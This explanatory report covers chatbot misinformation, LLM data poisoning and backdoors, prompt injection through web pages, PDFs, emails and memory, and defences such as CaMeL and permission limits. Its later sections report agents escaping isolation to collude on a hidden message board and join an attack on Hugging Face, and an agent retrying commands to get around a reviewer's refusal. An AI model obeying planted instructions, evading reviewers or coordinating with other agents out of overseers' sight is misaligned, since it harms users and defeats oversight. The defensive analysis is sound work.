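NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sources, regularly tests chatbots on false news stories. Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false* reports that the August 2025 audit asked ten chatbots about each of ten false claims neutrally, with a leading question, and as a malicious user would. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of answers. The rate a year earlier was 18%, according to Mezha.Media's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*.

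The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* links the increase to web search. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in 2024 and none in 2025. If every answer they gave either repeated or debunked the false claim, search also raised the share of claims they debunked, from 51% to 65%.

The differences between individual chatbots are less informative. Claude's rate of false answers was 10% and Gemini's was 17%, but with 30 questions each, that is three false answers against five. A third of the questions also simulated a malicious user, which tests something other than resistance to misleading pages.

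A newer test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The questions treated recent false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia as true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories and failed less often than the search engines did. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the search engines' own links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories. The comparison isn't exact, because NPR counted a search engine as failing only if all the relevant links on its first page were false. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the failure rate as an average, but false stories matter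 most to the people who ask about them.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit from September, before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited a partisan site made to look like local news, and only one identified such a site as partisan. Readers who aren't told that a site is partisan lack a reason to doubt the answer, though the answer may still be true.

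In November, the news agency AFP reported that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had repeated a false accusation of misconduct against a Senate candidate in Texas when NewsGuard asked about it. The accusation resembled Russian disinformation. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available at first.

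AFP also cites a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, in which almost 40% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes another study, in which 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error and 10.9% contained a clear error or misleading claim. The studies probably differ in what they counted as an error and which questions they asked, so neither gives a general error rate.

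Many of these errors occurred without an attacker. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave election day as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a postal ballot, which is a week too late. In the study NPR describes, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of questions on how to vote, although it repeated falsehoods least often in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used a programming interface without some of Claude's safeguards, while the researchers said that Claude's web version gave comparable results. Rejecting a propaganda story and finding the current deadline are different tasks, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

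### Whether the Pravda network grooms models

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda. NewsGuard and others accuse it of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false stories so that language models will repeat them. Mezha.Media reports that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project found the sites so awkward to use that it concluded they were meant for AI systems rather than people. In one NewsGuard test, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

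Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Centrum.cz reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the network's German site. When they put 30 questions to chatbots, the answers cited the network only twice. The two results don't directly conflict, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the network, and the tests used different questions.

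One likely explanation for the difference is how well other sources cover a subject. NewsGuard's 2025 report observed that chatbots make mistakes when only malicious sources offer information. That year, six of ten chatbots repeated a false claim that the head of Moldova's parliament had insulted his own people. Few reliable outlets had probably written about the insult, since it never happened. By contrast, Centrum.cz reports a test of seven well-known Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of questions correctly and never openly endorsed the propaganda. The tests differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the way the Senate candidate's case changed once fact-checks appeared.

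The same weakness may affect whole languages. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern also appeared in other countries with little media freedom, where readers too would have trouble finding independent sources.

When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has usually found that page through search, although the term "grooming" suggests that the network changes what models learn in training. Centrum.cz uses the 250-document experiment as evidence for the training explanation, but that experiment planted a secret trigger, which doesn't have to compete with accurate reporting as a claim about the war does. The network may still affect what models learn about obscure subjects, but there is stronger evidence that it misleads chatbots when they search for such subjects.

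Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) recounts a Guardian report about another such operation, a fake think tank that published a hundred reports in nine days to make chatbots argue for Israel. An advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This shows that a government would pay to influence chatbots, but not that the site changed their answers.

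### Ranking sources

A search system can rank reliable sites higher or block unreliable ones. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content in Co-STORM, which stopped their attack. They conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but measured quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the rating doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for a question such as how to cancel a subscription. For a question about a medical dose, the protection seems worth the loss of Reddit comments.

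Ranking by website fails when attackers publish on reputable sites. Dark Sourcery reportedly used university and government sites as well as forums. Blocking one site may also fail, because the same source can publish elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

Filtering by style doesn't work well either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the planted extracts were more fluent than real user comments, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would have tended to remove the real ones.

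### Checking claims against independent sources

In the Bayesian example, the result is 59% or 21% depending on whether the sources are independent. A system that checks claims should therefore count separate origins rather than pages, and treat 150 sites that republish one story as a single source. Some chatbots can do this at least occasionally. When NPR asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to originate from Chinese state media.

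For some questions, one good source is enough. A system asked for a bank's helpline could accept only a number that appears on the bank's own website, even if many other pages give a different one. This rule would block most fake support numbers without requiring the model to judge the writing on other pages.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that asking a model to inspect every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls, or 7% to 11% if it inspected only user-written pages. They didn't test how many planted comments these inspections would catch. Checking doesn't help when there are no independent sources yet, as with a story invented that morning. In that case, the system should tell the user that it found only one source and couldn't confirm the claim.

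### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which limits how much any one document can affect the answer. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages, and the system then combines the answers. This resembles the training method that splits data among many models and lets them vote, except that RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages.

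Simple voting doesn't work on free text, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the answers, counts each one at most once per answer, and has the model write a final response from the common ones without seeing the passages again. The other version combines the next-word probabilities that the model produces from each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so one bad passage has only limited influence on which word is chosen.

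On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, it could also guarantee a correct answer whatever an attacker wrote, as long as the number of malicious passages stayed within a fixed limit, while ordinary retrieval could not guarantee any. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of simulated attacks from over 90% to about 10%. These results come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the method should also apply to newer ones because the guarantee comes from how the system combines answers.

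Its main limitation is that accurate, useful passages must outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one bad passage among ten. They consider this realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. But on a thinly covered subject, ten results might include three planted pages, two accurate ones and five that don't answer the question, and the false answer would win three votes to two. Sites in a network that copy one another would each get a vote unless the system first grouped them by origin. Answering from each passage separately could also fail when a question requires combining facts from different documents.

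More recent research hasn't removed this condition. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples several small sets from eight retrieved texts and combines the model's internal representations of them. In its standard test, only one of the eight texts is poisoned.

Separate answers might also help with the failure that Pradhan and Goley found. Their models usually noticed impossible statistics when they reviewed a claim on its own but ignored them when combining sources, so a system could review each document before combining any. The reviewer would have to be better than the models they tested, which also found fault with every valid claim.

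## Instructions hidden in outside content, and how they persist and spread

Prompt injection changes the task an AI system carries out, whereas an assistant that repeats a false dose from a web page is still doing what the user asked. For example, a clinic's letter might contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any AI system to forward the patient's prescription list to an outside address. An assistant that can only summarise letters might mention or repeat the instruction, but an agent with access to email could send the list.

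### How a model decides what counts as an instruction

A language model receives the operator's instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and the outside document $d$ as one sequence of tokens. From that sequence it calculates the probability of each possible continuation $y$:

$$P(y\mid s,u,d).$$

Nothing in this calculation lets the model use facts from $d$ while preventing it from following instructions in $d$. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to treat the parts differently, but the markers are tokens too. The model still has to infer who has authority from the markers, the wording and the position of each passage. It usually does this correctly, but attackers look for wording that causes a mistake.

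Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why the fix doesn't work for language models. Because a database handles commands and stored values differently, a programmer can send the two separately, and the database will then never run a value as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, so it can't enforce that separation.

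A model has to judge which requests in a document fall within the job the user gave it. Ignoring them all wouldn't work, because a clinic's letter may properly ask a pharmacy to change a dose, and a user who tells an agent to deal with the morning's email wants it to act on what strangers have written.

### A quiz with an invisible question

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this judgement with a harmless algebra quiz. He gave it as a PDF to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and asked each for a complete worked answer sheet. The control version had five problems and an optional challenge. The second version looked the same on the page but had additions in its text layer, which software reads and people don't see. These were a request that an AI solver identify its provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, text from the film *The Shining*,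 and an ordinary sixth problem, $t^2-11t+24=0$.

Neither assistant visibly complied with the first three additions, but both solved the sixth problem, correctly giving 3 and 8. Neither had added a sixth answer on the control quiz. Claude noted that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex said it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content rather than instructions, but still solved the problem.

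Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the experiment can't give a failure rate. It is also debatable whether answering the sixth problem was a failure, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet, the file did contain that problem, and both assistants disclosed where it came from. Howard objects that the hidden text expanded the job beyond what the user had authorised. An extra quadratic is harmless, but the same behaviour could do a lot of harm if hidden text added a line to a pharmacy's order form. In these few runs, the assistants resisted text that was plainly addressed to an AI system but accepted text that looked like more of the same work, which an attacker would probably prefer to use.

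### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers use system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests, to report how well their models resist prompt injection. Several recent cards use attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs contests, called arenas, in which entrants try to hijack AI agents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results Anthropic published in July for its own models and its rivals'. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results on 1,810 attacks from this year's arenas. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

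| Model | Developer reporting the result | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards enabled | OpenAI | 8.5% |

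GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates because the developers used different sets of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. As a rough guess, Astra's rate on Anthropic's set would be about 6% if its improvement over Sol carried over.

Anthropic has since replaced Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But it refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic evaluated as agents, so resistance to prompt injection and refusal of harmful requests don't necessarily improve together.

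A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, somewhat more than the measured 2.0%. The gap is much larger over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's rates on an older Gray Swan test as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independence would predict 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Presumably attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed within a few attempts in others, so repeating an attack in a difficult scenario gains the attacker little. But attackers can look for easier scenarios or spread their attempts over many victims. One message to each of 1,000 agents, at 0.2% each, would succeed twice on average.

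How often these attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. None of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

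Browser agents have improved faster. Attacks on Opus 4.8, from May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to another VentureBeat article. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Even in a random sample of 129 scenarios, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic chose these scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and an attacker would search for others.

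Smaller models, at least, remain most vulnerable in graphical computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models in resisting adaptive attackers during coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan test, it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical use. A plausible reason is that a screenshot combines the user's windows and a stranger's text in a single picture, which makes it harder to infer where each sentence came from.

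Attacks succeeded much less often in OpenAI's internal tests than in the arena. The success rate of indirect injections by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so this result partly measures resistance to attacks like those used in training. The arena attacks are more informative because they came from outside the company.

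### Attacks on the web and in email

Most of the attacks that security companies have found in use are attempts at fraud. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns discovered by the security company Zscaler. In one, a page posing as documentation for a programming library contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying an attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained instructions for agents to treat it as the real one. Both groups of attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

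Zscaler then ran its own agent on these sites with 26 models. Four models made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one.

In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on phishing emails that Barracuda, another security company, had found. Each contained an ordinary lure for the recipient and hidden text for the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. Because users trust their own assistants, a person who would otherwise overlook the email might open it if their assistant listed it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Zscaler's figures come from its own tests, not counts of victims.

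### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

David C thinks there is a good chance that programmers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they can fix SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, and considering not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which was already known in the 1990s. Those attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

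The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic got an adaptive attacker's success rate down to 1%, but describes that rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

David C argues that there can be no guarantee, which is consistent with the low rates of 2026, because a model without a guarantee can still fail very rarely. But his argument gives little indication of how low the rate could go. People receive facts and orders through the same ears, yet, as Schneier and Raghavan observe, a drive-through worker won't hand over the cash drawer when a customer asks for it. A model might learn to judge authority as well as that worker does. A guarantee like the one for databases would have to come from software outside the model.

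### Training, labels and filters

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the operator's above the user's and both above anything in a document. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to generate attacks and trains the model to resist them while still finishing legitimate tasks. This protection adds little overhead after training and works in every product that uses the model. Like KataGo's repairs, it may fail against attacks nobody had found before training.

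Labelling outside text is an easier defence. Microsoft's spotlighting marks third-party passages to show the model where they begin and end. David C cites Microsoft's finding that this makes injection harder, and says that even simple tags around outside text can help. Labels don't guarantee protection, because the model may still follow instructions inside the labelled text.

A filter checks text before it reaches the model, or what the model is about to do. Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements from emails and documents. For the quiz, that would have meant comparing the text layer with the printed page and deleting the sixth problem. Stripping could also delete useful text, since PDFs carry a text layer partly so that assistive software can read them to blind people. David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in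 endless ways.

Safeguards have had mixed results in tests. They cut attackers' success rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent by a factor of about 60, but after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical agent they had prevented only about a quarter of the breaches. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Once the attackers adapted to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

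### Limits on permissions and human approval

Other defences assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what they can do. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's information, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's letter, for example, can't open the pharmacy's patient records, because the stranger can't. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so it works however cleverly the attacker writes.

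It also prevents agents from doing much of what people want them for. An agent that reads a clinic's letter and then updates the patient's record needs access to both. The pharmacy could divide the work, so that one process reads letters and fills in a form with fixed fields, and a second process with access to the records sees only the form. A wrong dose in the letter could still end up in the form, but a request to email the prescription list couldn't, because the form has no field for it.

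Requiring human approval is the usual compromise for risky actions. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, instructions on when to stop and ask the user. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
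| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only slightly, probably because Astra was already cautious. These tests measure an agent's general carefulness, so they don't show how often approval stops an injection. The policy also leaves the model to decide when to ask, and hidden text might convince it that the user has already agreed. A payment system that blocks every transfer until a person clicks a button doesn't have this weakness.

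The user can still approve a request without thinking. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious, the user will typically approve harmless requests for 100 working days before a malicious one appears. Approval is therefore most useful for a few rare actions that could do serious harm, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

Codex can have a second model review certain commands instead of asking the user. This interrupts the user less but relies on the agent accepting the reviewer's refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did.

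### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

The strongest protection is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. According to David C, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich was one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a pharmacist asks the agent to find the new dose in a clinic's latest letter and email it to the patient. The first model receives only this request. It writes a short program that opens the letter, extracts the dose, looks up the patient's address and sends the email. The second model reads the letter and returns the dose, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks before each action whether the pharmacy's rules allow the action to use those values. In the earlier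 notation, the plan depends on $s$ and $u$ alone, and $d$ can only supply values for it. A hidden line in the letter can't add a step, because the model that chooses the steps never receives the letter's text.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used a little under three times as many tokens. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a pharmacy that handles confidential records, though a company that wants a cheap general-purpose assistant may well disagree. The figures come from 2025 models, and a better planner might close some of the gap in completed tasks.

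CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions an outsider can cause, so it offers little protection against false information in the letter. If the clinic wrote "daily" by mistake, or a forger wrote it on purpose, the agent will email the wrong dose. The design is also poorly suited to a request to do whatever the letter asks, because that can't be turned into a fixed program in advance. And somebody has to write the rules, which will either let some harmful transfers through or interrupt the user with approval requests.

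Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from and, according to PYMNTS, uses this to prevent indirect injection by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. David C prefers safeguards of this kind to trying to keep malicious text away from the model. They can work alongside training, limiting the harm from each failure while training makes failures less frequent by producing a model that rarely follows third-party instructions.

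### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection that the agent saves as a note can take effect weeks later, when the user has no reason to be suspicious. The attack works only if the agent stores the text, recalls it in a later task and acts on it.

A single note planted in an agent's memory can do harm in many later tasks. Suppose the agent recalls the note in one task out of ten and acts on it in one out of five of those. The chance of harm is 2% per task, but the chance of harm at least once in 100 tasks is about 87% if the tasks are independent. An attack that is unlikely to get into memory may therefore still be worth trying for an attacker.

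In the 2024 experiment *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues planted malicious records in the memory or knowledge base of three agents, one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that handled health records. The malicious records took effect when a trigger phrase appeared in the user's request. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by 1% or less. These results are old, and the attacker could write to the memory directly. In 2025, Dong and colleagues planted records without direct access, using only conversation with agents whose users shared a memory.

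Businesses have started using the same idea for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that some companies had put on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. It counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants stored the note or gave different advice because of it.

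Ranking instructions by source offers little protection here, because the company's text arrives as the user's own message and the assistant gives it the user's authority. Asking the user to confirm each new memory would catch some of these notes. Recording each note's author and date would help later, because the assistant could then discount a company's claims about its own trustworthiness. Developers could also stop an agent from writing to its memory while it reads outside text, but then it couldn't save useful facts from those documents either.

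### Instructions that pass between agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, a hostile instruction can include a request to pass it on. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in a laboratory with emails that made AI assistants copy the hostile text into their replies. If each hijacked agent writes to $k$ others and each of those complies with probability $p$, it hijacks $kp$ new agents on average. As in an epidemic, the message tends to spread when $kp$ is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

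An agent that writes to 20 others can therefore start a growing outbreak if more than 5% of them comply. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, it would have to write to more than 500. The rate between agents could be higher, though, because agents may well trust a message from an agent they work with more than an unfamiliar web page.

OpenAI tested one step of this process in September 2026. It gave an agent a browsing task but no internet access. The agent could reach a simulated message board, where messages urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate is probably much higher than in ordinary work. The test also didn't measure whether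 a hijacked agent would recruit others.

OpenAI based the test partly on a real case. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An agent that joined after reading the board was acting on a message from something other than its developer or user, although this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense because no outsider had planted an instruction.

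On problems similar to those in the July evaluation, Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of a sample of runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. OpenAI says these measurements do not cover agents working for the same user in the same Codex system, although it had noticed them communicating in internal tests. Such agents have the most legitimate reasons to exchange messages, which makes a hostile message harder to recognise.

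### Systems that learn on the job

Most deployed models have fixed weights, and their stored notes are a limited substitute for learning. A human pharmacist gets better at the job by doing it, and an AI system that replaced one might also need to learn from its daily work, by updating its weights. Such a system would face the risks of both use and training. Anyone who can send it a letter could supply a training example, and if the system learned something false from the letter, the error would be in its weights rather than in a note that could be deleted.

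Nightly learning would also give attackers quicker feedback. Someone who plants text for pretraining may wait months for the next model, and may never find out whether the attack worked. With nightly learning, they could send a letter on Monday, test the system on Tuesday and send a better letter that afternoon. Developers currently have time to filter the data before training and test the model before release, but nightly learning would leave only a few hours for both.

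If two hostile letters a day got into the training data, there would be 250 after 125 days, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. That number may not carry over to a system that is already trained, but two letters a day might go unnoticed.

Errors can also build up without an attacker. If the system misreads one letter and enters "daily" in ten patients' records, it may later learn from those records as if they were ten separate confirmations. Each time this happens, the error looks better supported.

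The best-known failure is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within a day after users taught it to post racist messages. A modern system would probably resist such obvious abuse, but a plausible change to one drug's schedule would be much harder to catch.

A developer could hold new examples back for a few weeks, test each update and keep earlier versions to return to. But a manufacturer's correction ought to take effect the same day, so the system could put urgent corrections in its notes, with their source attached, and change its weights only after someone has checked them. If the pharmacy discovers a fault after 60 days and returns to an earlier version, it loses 60 days of useful learning, unless it has kept records that let it repeat the training without the bad letters.

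The developer would also have to decide whether copies of the system share what they learn. If each pharmacy's copy learns separately, an attacker has to corrupt them one at a time, but the others don't benefit when one learns to recognise a forgery. Sharing lets every copy recognise the forgery, but it also spreads the effects of any forgery that succeeds against one copy.

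## People and machines compared, and whether the gap is closing

A fair test of whether a pharmacist or an AI system is easier to fool would give both the same forged letters, the same time to read them and the same incentive to avoid mistakes. It would also let the attacker adapt as freely to one as to the other. Few experiments meet all four conditions.

Human participants in these comparisons often have little at stake. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks and deceptive websites. The people weren't told that the study was about deception, but those working alone entered fictional personal details, so they had little to lose by being careless. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested only agents, and its reviewers objected that the results were hard to interpret without a human baseline. The researchers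 agreed, but replied that a proper baseline would require participants whose demographics matched the census and a cover story that didn't make them suspicious.

It is even harder to give the attacker equal freedom against people and machines. A human pharmacist who kept receiving forged letters would call the police long before the thousandth. But a forger can test thousands of letters on a copy of the software, which has no record of earlier attempts if each one starts a new conversation, and then send the one that works to every pharmacy that uses the system.

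A test that allows the same few attempts against each therefore measures judgement fairly but understates how exposed the software would be in use.

### Adversarial images

The longest-running comparison involves pictures. An adversarial example is an image with a change no larger than a set bound, chosen to make a model's error as large as possible. If $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model and $L$ the model's loss, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

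$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y).$$

The condition under the "max" means no colour value in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The attacker usually finds $\delta$ with the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. Starting from a small random change, the attack program moves every value a short step in the direction that increases the loss, returns any value that has passed the bound to it, and calculates the gradient again. With steps of 2 and a bound of 8, a value that starts unchanged and always moves the same way reaches the bound in four steps. Each change is hard to see, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the small effects of these changes on the model add up.

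An ordinary network on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, classifies 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, greatly improves accuracy under attack. The table shows the best such accuracy among the listed methods, by year of publication.

| Year | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
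| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The 2024 record still stood in April 2026. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that such figures are upper bounds, because someone may find a stronger attack. Stronger attacks have already lowered some entries' scores. One method fell from 75.3% on the leaderboard's standard attacks to 73.1% against an attack adapted to it.

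Making a model robust also still reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models classify 82% to 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.4% for its best ordinary reference model. A substantial difference remains when the robust and ordinary models have the same architecture.

### How well people do on the same images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the 73.7% record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and estimated human accuracy on attacked images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team classified those 2,629 images and got about 64% right. If they would also have classified the rest correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%.

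Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. The attack had made them ambiguous or turned them into fairly clear pictures of something else. Without these images, the network scored 79.5% and people an estimated 96.5%, so the gap stayed at about 17 percentage points.

Three researchers are a very small sample, and the comparison favours people because the attacker had adapted the images to the network. Attackers can't adapt images to people in the same way, because nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) got around this by designing images to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. They showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. In one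 condition, people had to label a picture as either a cat or a dog when it showed something else, such as an aeroplane, and they chose the attacker's class more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that adversarial changes to images slightly influence people's choices even without a time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In three experiments with about 390 people each, they favoured the version that networks scored as more cat-like, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points above chance. The effect on networks can be much stronger, as such changes can make a network mistake an elephant for a clock. An earlier paper, *What do adversarial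 images tell us about human vision?*, had found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for superficial cues such as colour. But it tested other kinds of images, so it doesn't refute the later result.

These experiments leave two explanations open, as Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge. People may really be more robust, perhaps because the brain's feedback connections let it re-examine an image. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to images that nobody knows how to make.

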